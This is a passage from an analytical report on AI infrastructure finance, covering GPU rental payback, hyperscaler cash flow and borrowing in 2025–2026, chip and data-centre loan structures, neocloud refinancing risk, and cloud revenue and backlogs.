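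Discounts matter more. In October 2025, prices on one-year H100 contracts were about 40% below the composite of posted prices, and the same discount on a GB200 rack would lengthen the payback period to 14 months. Prices on five-year contracts are much lower still. At the lowest one Cape Fear Advisors found, a data centre needs just over five years to repay its cost, which may be as long as its chips last.

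The rest of the explanation is that the owner's income is the tenant's cost. If the hyperscalers rented out everything they bought for AI in 2026 at the lower advertised rates, tenants would owe them about $810 billion a year. If developers spent half of their revenue on rent, users would have to pay $1.6 trillion a year to support the 2026 purchases alone, nearly all of the market Bain expects in 2031. Some owners could therefore recover their costs in a year during a shortage, but most of the industry could not do so at once. Rents would have to fall towards what users' spending can support, or cloud companies would have to leave chips idle.

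How far rents might fall depends on competition. Cahn argued in 2024 that GPU time was turning into a commodity sold by the hour. He expects competition in businesses with high fixed costs and low running costs, such as airlines, to push prices down to the cost of running the equipment. For a GB200 that is about 30 cents an hour, and an owner charging that rate would recover none of the purchase price. In the same post, Cahn warned that the market was overestimating how well H100s would hold their value. H100 rents fell until late 2025, then rose.

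Investors at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz think the shortage will last longer than this. 董's *顶尖风投a16z* reports their claim that manufacturers have sold almost every GPU before making it, whereas telecom companies in the 1990s laid fibre before they had customers for it. The firm was launching a fund to invest in AI infrastructure at the time. Advance sales show strong demand for the chips, but companies can rent them with money raised from investors rather than earned from customers. J.P. Morgan Asset Management noted in January that many leading models lost money on each interaction.

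Carpinelli and colleagues treat future demand as the main uncertainty. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that after two years of roughly 1,000% growth nobody could usefully forecast the third. They consider building too little as serious a risk as building too much, because a developer without enough compute has to raise prices, limit use or give weaker answers, and may lose customers to a rival.

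The economists are firmer that recovering the cost of chips quickly does not protect free cash flow. Companies that build for a permanent rise in demand must keep replacing their chips frequently. This permanently raises capital expenditure relative to revenue and limits how much of the profit shareholders can receive.

Fast growth in chip purchases increases the cash drain further. Suppose each dollar spent on chips returns 40 cents a year for five years, doubling the owner's money. If purchases grow 70% a year, roughly the increase JPMorgan expects for the hyperscalers in 2027, chips bought over the previous five years bring in only 53 cents for each dollar the company now spends on new ones. If purchases grow 20% a year instead, they bring in $1.20.

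The same arithmetic helps reconcile the Bank of Italy's one-year figure with the forecast in SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) that the industry would need a decade or more to break even. SiliconANGLE compared nearly $4 trillion of spending by 2030 with just under $2 trillion of AI revenue. Spending can exceed revenue by that much for years while many individual racks make money, as long as each year's purchases are much larger than the last and someone is willing to fund the difference.

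## Is the spending paid for from operating cash flow or from debt?

In 2025, each of the four hyperscalers generated enough cash to cover its capital expenditure, though some had begun to borrow. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more cash than their operations generated, while Microsoft had cash left over.

The change was largest at Amazon, which had free cash flow of $47.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2024. Two years later, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion and attributed it mainly to higher spending on property and equipment for AI.

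| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $112.7 billion | $65.0 billion | $47.7 billion |
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
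| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 49% over the two years, so the business itself did not weaken. Its purchases more than tripled. (The purchases column is the difference between the other two and leaves out money Amazon got back from sales and incentives.)

Meta started with a larger share of its operating cash flow left after capital expenditure. In 2025, its capital expenditure was $72.2 billion and its operating cash flow was $115.8 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, its capital expenditure was 80% higher than a year earlier, while its operating cash flow was only about 9% higher.

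### The third quarter of 2026

| | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $42.4 billion | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion | 179% |
| Alphabet | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | 121% |
| Meta | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | 106% |
| Microsoft | Not comparable | $45.2 billion, including finance leases | $18.6 billion | Not comparable |

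Together the four companies spent $26 billion more than they generated. Alphabet's figures are from its own results, and Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese business news report, compares the free cash flow of all four. Amazon's operating cash flow is the sum of the other two columns. Its spending of $75.9 billion is slightly below the $78.7 billion that its divisions spent, probably because it is net of sales and incentives.

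The companies also define free cash flow differently. Meta subtracts the principal it repays on finance leases. Microsoft's $45.2 billion includes equipment obtained through such leases, which require little cash at the start, so adding the full amount to free cash flow would overstate the cash Microsoft generated.

Part of Alphabet's shortfall is temporary. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's quarterly filing that it paid a $5.2 billion European fine over its Android phone software. Without the fine, free cash flow would have been about −$3.9 billion. Also adding back the $3.2 billion Alphabet put into inventory would bring it close to break-even, but that spending may continue. Yicai links the inventory to Alphabet's sales of TPU systems, for which it has to buy equipment in advance, so inventory will keep growing if those sales do.

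Alphabet's next quarter looks harder to fund. Rijo calculates that the company must spend $63–73 billion in the last three months of 2026 to meet its spending forecast for the year. Its third-quarter operating cash flow would have been $47.5 billion even without the fine.

Meta recorded a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The charge reduced profit immediately, but it reduces cash only when Meta pays. Adding $9.9 billion to Meta's free cash flow would therefore not give a reliable estimate of its normal level. If Meta had not paid by the end of September, the settlement did not contribute to the shortfall and will reduce free cash flow in a later quarter.

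Microsoft's surplus was partly due to late deliveries, which held its spending about $5 billion below plan. If it had paid that $5 billion in cash, it would still have had about $14 billion left.

According to Yicai, the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings forecasts that six companies (the four hyperscalers, Oracle and SpaceX) will, as a group, have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and recover only by about 2029. Microsoft was still an exception to the shortfall in the autumn.

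### Bonds and new shares

The simplest way for a hyperscaler to borrow is to sell bonds, which pay investors interest and return their principal on a fixed date. The whole company owes the money, so if Alphabet's AI chips earned nothing, it would have to pay bondholders from search advertising revenue, and shareholders would bear the loss first.

In the autumn of 2025, Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds, Meta $30 billion, Alphabet about $25 billion and Amazon $15 billion. In February 2026, Alphabet sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds and much larger amounts of bonds with shorter terms.

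With its 100-year bond, Alphabet has in effect promised to pay £60 million a year for a century, which is trivial for a company of its size. The final repayment hardly matters, even though a company that replaces its chips every five years would buy 20 sets before making it. At an interest rate of about 6%, £1 billion due in 2126 is worth roughly £3 million today.

Repeated borrowing is a bigger problem. Suppose a company borrows $100 for 30 years to buy chips that last five. If it sets aside $20 of the chips' earnings each year, it can buy the next set without borrowing. If it spends those earnings on expansion and borrows again for each new set, it will owe $300 when it buys its third set, which is worth $100.

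The hyperscalers are a long way from that point. If Amazon borrowed its entire $42.4 billion shortfall over the latest twelve months at 5.5%, interest would be about $2.3 billion a year, or 1.4% of operating cash flow. Amazon's chief executive told investors the company could fund its plans, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026).

Selling shares avoids repayment altogether, at the cost of giving new investors a part of future profits. Alphabet chose this route on a large scale in June 2026. Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026) set out the original plan:

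- $30 billion of new shares and convertible preferred stock, which pays a dividend and later turns into ordinary shares
- $40 billion of shares that Alphabet would sell gradually on the stock market, starting in the third quarter
- $10 billion of shares sold directly to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built

Investors wanted more stock than Alphabet first offered, so it enlarged the sale to a maximum of $90 billion (Cleary Gottlieb, *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings*, 2026). *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet raised $84.8 billion. Both totals must include most or all of the $40 billion programme of gradual sales, so Alphabet did not receive all of this money in June.

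Alphabet will not spend all of this money on chips. According to Pulse 2.0's *Alphabet Raises $80 Billion To Expand AI Infrastructure And Compute Capacity* (2026), Alphabet expected about $30 billion from the gradual sales to go toward taxes due when employees receive their shares. Companies record those tax payments outside free cash flow, so Alphabet needs more outside money than its reported shortfall.

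In the third quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, together more than four times its free cash flow deficit. It bought back no shares. Raising money well ahead of need makes sense because, according to Gerut, Alphabet's spending may rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027.

Meta is preparing to do something similar but had not announced a share sale by late October. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) notes that Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities. That would cover the deficit for almost ten years at the third quarter's rate.

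*Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a filing in which Meta says it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. The purpose of the new shares gives Meta a reason to stress this possibility. Still, the sum makes sense only if Meta expects its spending to exceed its cash flow by far more than it did in 2026.

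### Renting the building

A company can also lease a data centre instead of buying it. A developer finds a site with a power connection, and a hyperscaler or neocloud signs a lease. The developer shows that lease to lenders to borrow the cost of construction. Once the building opens, the developer repays the loan from the tenant's rent.

Companies generally add a lease to their balance sheets only when it begins, so much of what they have committed to spend does not appear there at first. Alphabet's filing for the third quarter lists $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that have not yet started. It also lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, but only part of this relates to AI, because the total includes video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity.

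If the price of renting compute falls, the tenant bears the loss first, because it owes the same rent on the building whatever the chips earn. The developer and its lenders lose if the tenant goes bankrupt or leaves at the end of the lease and nobody else will rent the site at that price. The debt usually lasts longer than the chips, but it pays for a building that can hold several generations of them.

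Alphabet has also taken on some of the risk in other companies' leases. Rijo found $98.5 billion of guarantees for data centres and power equipment owned by others. Alphabet pays only if a tenant or borrower defaults, so it will probably never owe the full amount. But tenants would be most likely to default in a slump in demand for compute, when Alphabet's own chips would also be earning less.

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana goes further in separating owner from tenant. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to own the site, with Blue Owl's funds taking 80% and Meta 20%. The venture is a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one set of assets and the debt against them.

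The money moves through the vehicle in four steps:

1. Bond investors, led by the asset manager Pimco, lend most of the roughly $27 billion needed.
2. The joint venture builds the data centre and owns the buildings and the long-lived power and cooling equipment.
3. Meta rents the site for an initial four years, with options to extend, and runs its AI equipment there.
4. The joint venture uses Meta's rent to pay the bondholders, whose bonds run until 2049.

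Lenders would not normally accept a four-year lease as security for a debt of more than 20 years, so Meta also gave the joint venture a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the site has lost value, Meta makes a payment, up to a cap. Losses beyond the cap fall first on the joint venture's owners, then on the bondholders.

Meta gets flexibility and keeps the debt out of its own borrowing, but it still carries much of the risk. The bonds will outlast about five sets of chips, though they don't pay for the chips. Even so, the buildings will have to attract a paying tenant long after the first chips have gone, and that tenant will have to fund each new set.

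### A chip loan that the customer's rent repays

Loans secured on the chips must be repaid much faster. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan of this kind for Anthropic that pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems.

Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several banks. The loans go to a special-purpose vehicle, which buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and principal, and the racks serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the amount they are owed is never much more than the value of the vehicle's machines.

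| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | First, with A2 | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | First, with A1 | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, profits from each system the vehicle buys. In return, it has promised to cover the A1 and A2 lenders' losses, up to a reported $29 billion. Epoch AI treats the gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B as an upper limit on the promise's value to lenders, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders.

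The rate on A1 depends on Treasury yields, but the average across the whole loan is probably about 6%. At that rate, equal yearly payments over five years come to about $8.2 billion. If the vehicle borrowed the full price of the racks at the start, the debt would fall as in the table below. The last two columns show what the racks would sell for if their resale price fell 18% a year, the rate at which A100 rental prices fell, or 40% a year.

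| End of year | Debt left | Debt as a share of the racks' original price | Resale value, falling 18% a year | Resale value, falling 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.4 billion | 82% | 82% | 60% |
| 2 | $21.9 billion | 63% | 67% | 36% |
| 3 | $15.0 billion | 44% | 55% | 22% |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | 22% | 45% | 13% |
| 5 | $0 | 0% | 37% | 8% |

The debt ends with the lease, so repaying it doesn't depend on what a five-year-old TPU will be worth. If market rents fall, the lenders aren't hurt as long as Anthropic keeps paying. Anthropic would bear the loss, because it would be paying 2026 prices for compute that rivals could rent for less.

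The lenders' risk is that if Anthropic failed, rents would probably be falling too. If Anthropic stopped paying after two years and resale prices had fallen 40% a year, the racks would sell for about $12.4 billion, against $21.9 billion of debt. If the vehicle had repaid all three groups of lenders in proportion, it would still owe the A1 and A2 lenders $19 billion. Broadcom would cover their $6.6 billion shortfall, and the B lenders would lose their remaining $2.9 billion. If prices had fallen 18% a year instead, a sale would repay all the lenders.

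Anthropic also needs data centres to house the TPUs. Epoch AI traced $15.2 billion of debt behind five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and make available to Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. Fluidstack's lease there lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the TPUs.

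Google has agreed that if Fluidstack defaults, it will either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment that reduces the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf. Repayment of the building loan in its later years depends on someone filling Lake Mariner with a second set of chips, and Google has taken on part of the risk that nobody will.

### A chip loan that has to be refinanced

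A borrower is in a weaker position if its customer's contract ends before the debt does. In an invented example, a neocloud buys $100 million of AI equipment with $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan at 9%. A customer pays $30 million a year in rent, and running costs are $4 million a year, which leaves $26 million for the lender and the owner. The lender sets the payments at $20.6 million a year, which would repay the loan in five years.

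With a five-year contract, the neocloud keeps $5.4 million a year and owes nothing at the end. If the contract lasts only three years and the remaining loan balance is due when it ends, the neocloud still owes $36.2 million and needs a new loan to repay the old one. A new lender will look at what the three-year-old chips can earn over the next three years.

| Change in market rents since the contract began | Rent in year four | Present value of three more years, after running costs | Debt due |
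|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $30.0 million | $65.8 million | $36.2 million |
| Down 18% a year | $16.5 million | $25.1 million | $36.2 million |
| Down 40% a year | $6.5 million | $2.3 million | $36.2 million |

If rents hold, refinancing is easy. If they fall at the A100's historical pace, the chips still earn four times their running costs in year four but are worth $11 million less than the debt on them. The neocloud can cover that shortfall if it has saved the $16.3 million it earned during the contract, but a fast-growing one has probably spent that money on more chips. If rents fall 40% a year, the owner loses everything and the lender recovers very little.

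An owner could therefore go bankrupt when most of its chips' economic life is still left. An owner without debt would keep renting the chips out at a lower price.

CoreWeave has borrowed both with and without its chips as security. For the secured loans, a subsidiary holds the equipment and the customer's contract, and the lenders have first claim on the rent. In July 2025 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan of this kind to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. In May 2025 it also sold $2 billion of ordinary bonds at 9.25%, which are not secured on any particular chips or customer contract. The whole principal is due in 2030, when CoreWeave will have to repay it from whatever its fleet is earning or find new lenders.

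Oracle has a different mismatch, between long leases and a shorter customer contract. At the end of November 2025 it disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centres, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its reported contract with OpenAI, its largest AI customer, runs for about five years. If OpenAI does not renew, Oracle will owe at least ten more years of rent on buildings it filled for OpenAI. Unlike Alphabet or Amazon, Oracle does not have a huge consumer business to pay that rent. Its shareholders would take the loss first, then its bondholders.

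Oracle also burned about $10 billion of cash in that quarter. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45–50 billion during the year, roughly half from bonds and half from shares and similar securities. Selling that much stock diluted existing shareholders, but it reduced the risk that Oracle's debts would come due before it had collected enough rent from customers to repay them.

### Will lenders keep lending?

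Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term. When Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue. Lenders still committed nearly $50 billion for the chips and buildings, much of it before Anthropic's annualised revenue jumped to more than $47 billion by May 2026. They also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support, which suggests some investors were willing to bet on Anthropic itself.

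This is good evidence that money was available in 2026 for a leading AI developer. It is weaker evidence of what happens if revenue disappoints. Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold within months of the deals, so no lender has yet had to sell a gigawatt of used TPUs. The interest rates also reflect some doubt, since B lenders asked for 8.5% and Lake Mariner's lenders asked for 7.75%.

The guarantees may be harder to repeat than the loans. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by the end of 2028. At the first deal's level of debt per gigawatt, the total would approach $690 billion, with Broadcom backing about $600 billion of it. Repayments would reduce that over time, but lenders would be unlikely to value a guarantee of that size as highly as the first $30 billion. If the guarantees were called, Broadcom would have to pay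 just as its own chip sales were collapsing.

Officials at central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have worried more about what a slump would do to lenders. In October 2025, though, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that the boom had not relied on debt, so a bust would hurt shareholders without necessarily spreading through the financial system. That was a reasonable view of the hyperscalers at the time, but it is less reassuring after a year in which three of them ran out of free cash flow and vehicles such as Anthropic's borrowed tens of billions.

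In its December 2025 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England cited estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the largest technology companies, mostly as debt. The Bank warned that if AI share prices fell sharply, lenders could lose money as well as shareholders.

In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements drew attention to private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), which had provided more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. Outsiders can see little of what these loans contain, and insurers and pension funds supply much of the money. The IMF estimated the same month that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

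None of these institutions predicted a bust, and a loss on chips would not by itself cause a banking crisis. The hyperscalers could absorb years of poor returns. But Phillips writes that the boom depends on the "continued kindness of capital markets", and companies that have to refinance, like the neocloud in the example, are the most exposed. They must find new lenders on a fixed date, probably at the same time as many others with chips of the same age.

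If lenders pulled back, companies would buy fewer new chips, so existing chips would face less competition. That would support rental prices and protect some of the loans already made. But AI developers also rent compute with money from investors, so the same loss of confidence would reduce demand for the chips.

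## Do the companies that own the chips earn enough from them?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold about $110 billion of cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $71 billion a year earlier.

| | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | Not reported separately | |
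| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | 36% |

Cloud growth has been speeding up. AWS grew 20% in the third quarter of 2025, then 24%, 28%, 37% and 39% in the next four quarters, according to Amazon's quarterly results. Microsoft expects Azure to grow 49–50% in the last quarter of 2026, Yicai reports.

Operating profit is what remains after running costs and depreciation, so the AWS and Google figures include a charge for the chips in use. But they exclude the cost of chips that are not yet running and the return that investors expect.

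Microsoft reports profit only for the larger division that contains Azure. That division made a profit of $40.6 billion on sales of $76.8 billion, according to *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026). It also sells Microsoft 365, and office software costs far less to run than AI chips, so its 53% margin is a poor guide to Azure's. The gross margin on all of Microsoft's cloud services, the share of sales left after the direct cost of providing them, is more informative. It fell from 71% in the third quarter of 2024 to 68% a year later, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, so AI probably earns less per dollar of sales than the older services.

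Google Cloud's margin rose from 24% to 36% in a year, but part of its growth came from selling complete TPU systems, which brings in money once rather than every month, as renting out TPUs does. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said growth without these sales was "very, very strong" but gave no figure (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). The rest of the business would have grown 83% if the systems had brought in $3 billion, or 70% if they had brought in $5 billion.

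### The AI share

Amazon reports that Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use models from several developers, handled nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, and that the largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. Without starting figures, readers can't convert either multiple into dollars. Microsoft also prefers usage figures. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying by use for its Copilot assistants rose more than 75% in three months.

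Microsoft has, however, given one total for its AI revenue, which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, put at an annualised $37 billion in the quarter to March 2026. 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026) noted that Microsoft did not update the number in July. Microsoft's annual report did show $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports an outside estimate of OpenAI's share of that business, based on these filings. The estimate of around 70% is rough because it compares a year's actual revenue with one quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

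OpenAI then paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than Microsoft made from Xbox. At that rate, OpenAI would pay $40 billion a year, more than Nadella's March figure for Microsoft's whole AI business. If OpenAI's payments rose each quarter, they accounted for at least 25% of Microsoft's growth over the year.

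Some of the return on AI chips also comes as ordinary cloud revenue. Kurian says customers who build AI agents buy storage, databases and standard computing for them, and Amazon says the same about AWS. A strict count of AI revenue would exclude those purchases, though customers would have made some of them anyway.

### What AWS spends to grow

Amazon reports sales, profit and capital expenditure for AWS, so AWS is the easiest cloud business to check. The spending figures here are Fitzgerald's.

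| Per quarter | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $33.0 billion | $46.0 billion | $13.0 billion |
| Operating profit | $11.4 billion | $17.8 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $25 billion | $51 billion | $26 billion |

AWS did very well to turn nearly half of its extra sales into extra profit, even after some increase in depreciation. Applying the Hudson Labs percentages to AWS's sales gives depreciation of about $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $7.1 billion a year later. Sales rose by $8.2 billion over the same period, so the rise in depreciation equaled about a third of the rise in sales.

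Depreciation will take a larger share of AWS's sales. Suppose two thirds of the quarter's $51 billion in spending buys machines that last five years and the rest buys things that last 15. Once everything is running, that spending adds about $2 billion to depreciation in every later quarter, and four such quarters add $8 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40% from the third quarter of 2026 would add $18 billion to quarterly sales within a year, and the added depreciation would equal 43% of that. AWS's other costs were also about 43% of sales in early 2026. If they stayed at that share, the new business would earn a margin of about 14%, compared with 39% for AWS as a whole today. Amazon has so far prevented such a fall by cutting its other costs relative to sales, but it plans to spend more in 2027.

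Part of the gap between spending and sales comes from timing. A cloud company pays for land, construction and a power connection long before any customer arrives, though it can now start billing soon after it installs the chips. According to 鲍, Jassy told investors that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost immediately.

One chip every 14 seconds is about 570,000 a quarter, so AWS spent $90,000 for each chip it installed. That is well above the $62,500 that Carpinelli and colleagues estimated for a GPU and its share of the building. Some of the difference went to ordinary servers, and some must have gone to sites that are not yet open.

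The result therefore depends heavily on which year's spending is compared with sales. AWS's annualised revenue rose by $52 billion in the year to September 2026. If 70% of Amazon's purchases were for AWS, roughly its share in recent quarters, the extra revenue came to 35 cents per dollar spent in the same twelve months and 64 cents per dollar spent in the previous twelve.

On the assumptions used earlier for the hyperscalers' 2026 purchases, a data centre needs yearly income of about 26 cents per dollar of cost if its chips last five years, and 36 cents if they last three. AWS meets the five-year requirement on both comparisons, and the three-year requirement on the more favourable one. These comparisons somewhat overstate AWS's position, because older services that need few new chips produced some of the growth, and because the 26–36 cents excludes staff and software. Still, AWS appears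 to be earning enough on what it has already installed. Whether that holds for the much larger purchases of 2026 depends on demand in 2027 and 2028.

Supply, rather than demand, was the constraint in 2026. Jassy said in July that even $220 billion of spending would leave Amazon short of the capacity its customers wanted that year (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

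### Neoclouds after interest

A neocloud rents out similar chips but borrows much more of their price, so its operating margin can look healthy while little is left for its owners. For example, the hypothetical neocloud in the discussion of debt bought $100 million of equipment with an $80 million loan at 9%.

| First year | Chips depreciated over six years | Chips depreciated over five years |
|---|---|---|
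| Rent | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Running costs | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Depreciation | $16.7 million | $20.0 million |
| Operating profit | $9.3 million (31%) | $6.0 million (20%) |
| Interest | $7.2 million | $7.2 million |
| Profit after interest | $2.1 million (7%) | −$1.2 million (−4%) |

Assuming the chips last one year less turns a small profit into a loss. Interest falls to $1.7 million in the fifth year as the neocloud repays the loan, but a company that keeps borrowing to expand always has mostly new loans, on which interest is highest.

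CoreWeave's accounts have looked worse than the example. In the third quarter of 2025, depreciating its equipment over six years, it had revenue of $1.36 billion and operating profit of $52 million, and paid $311 million in interest. Its revenue has grown a lot since, and because it is opening sites so quickly, it carries many costs before the rent arrives. But interest of 23% of revenue leaves little room for rents to fall, whereas AWS could lose a third of its margin and still be very profitable.

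### Meta has no price to show

Because Meta uses most of its chips itself, no rent shows what they are worth, and their return has to appear in advertising sales.

Those sales are growing fast. Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter, to $64.6 billion. 凤凰网科技's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) reports that Google's advertising revenue grew 11%. Microsoft's search advertising grew 12%. If AI explained the whole gap in growth of about 15 percentage points between Meta and Google, it would add $7.7 billion a quarter to Meta's revenue, or $31 billion a year.

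If each dollar of capital expenditure must bring in the same 26 to 36 cents a year, Meta's 2025 spending requires $19–26 billion a year and its planned 2026 spending requires $37–50 billion. The $31 billion would cover the 2025 requirement but not the 2026 one, though most of the 2026 equipment has had little time to earn anything.

The $31 billion is a guess. It could be too high, because Meta may have grown faster than Google by finding new places to put advertisements or gaining users. It could also be too low, because Google uses AI to sell advertising too, so its own 11% growth probably includes some benefit, and because gains from AI in earlier years persist without adding to this year's growth. Meta could measure the gain by showing some users advertisements chosen by an older, cheaper system and comparing the revenue, but its published accounts contain only the totals.

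Leaving out the legal charge, operating profit rose 11% to $22.9 billion, by Yicai's calculation. Only about $2.3 billion of the $13.3 billion in extra revenue became extra profit. Some of the rest paid for work currently unrelated to advertising, including research on more advanced models and Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Meta told investors that Muse needs a lot of computing and that it expects to make the agent more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta says Muse can then be profitable once its revenue is large enough.

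Meta also rents computing, and Amazon lists it among the companies that signed new AWS agreements during the quarter. Meta's managers evidently think more compute is worth the market price, but they are forecasting the return on their own spending. Meta's results would look much the same whether AI earned enough to cover the cost of its chips or a strong advertising business made up for a poor return.

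### Who has promised to pay

Cloud companies answer doubts about future demand by pointing to their backlog, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. The backlog leaves out customers who pay as they go.

| | Backlog | Years of revenue at the third quarter's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | 2.6 |
| AWS | $578 billion | 3.1 |
| Google Cloud | More than $500 billion | More than 4 |

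Microsoft's backlog was 73% higher than a year earlier, according to its *FY27 Q1*. The table divides that backlog by revenue from all Microsoft's cloud services, including office software, because the contracts cover those too. AWS's backlog more than doubled over the year. Google Cloud's had already passed $500 billion in July, according to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026).

A few AI developers signed for a large part of this. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, as part of a deal that left Microsoft owning 27% of OpenAI, Parameter reported. Microsoft's backlog was $392 billion just before the deal and has since risen by $285 billion, so the OpenAI contract equals nearly nine tenths of the increase. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog, then $625 billion. OpenAI has since used some of that capacity and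 other customers have signed up, but OpenAI's share is probably still more than a third. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Azure services.

Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own shares in it, and Amazon signed another agreement with OpenAI in the third quarter. The three backlogs depend heavily on the same two customers, so they are not fully separate evidence of demand.

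These contracts are legally binding, which makes them better evidence than a sales forecast, but their value depends on whether the customer can pay. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend $250 billion, and much of that money will have to come from investors or from revenue it does not yet have. If OpenAI fell short, Microsoft could sue a company it partly owns, agree to smaller or later payments, or rent the chips to someone else. Finding another customer would be easy in a shortage like the one in 2026 but much harder in a slump, when OpenAI would be most likely to have trouble paying.

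So far, OpenAI seems to be paying Microsoft on a normal schedule. It owed $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about 66 days of OpenAI's purchases, which is not an unusual delay between big companies.

A backlog also commits the cloud company to spend. Microsoft can't bill OpenAI for a data centre until it is built. Much of the $677 billion will go on chips and buildings that Microsoft has yet to buy, at prices it may not yet know.

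### One payment, several revenues

OpenAI had already counted part of the $10 billion it paid Microsoft as revenue from users, so adding the two companies' sales overstates the size of the AI market. Sales through a cloud company's own marketplace increase the overstatement.

Suppose a business pays AWS $100 to use one of Anthropic's models through Bedrock. In this invented case, AWS keeps $20 and passes $80 to Anthropic, which then pays AWS $40 for computing. Under US accounting rules, AWS reports the full $100 as revenue if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its $20 commission if it acts as an agent.

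| | AWS reports the full price | AWS reports its commission |
|---|---|---|
| AWS revenue from the customer | $100 | $20 |
| AWS revenue from Anthropic | $40 | $40 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $80 | $80 |
| Total | $220 | $140 |

The customer paid $100 in both cases. Adding up company reports can therefore give totals for "AI revenue" that differ by half even when users spend the same amount.

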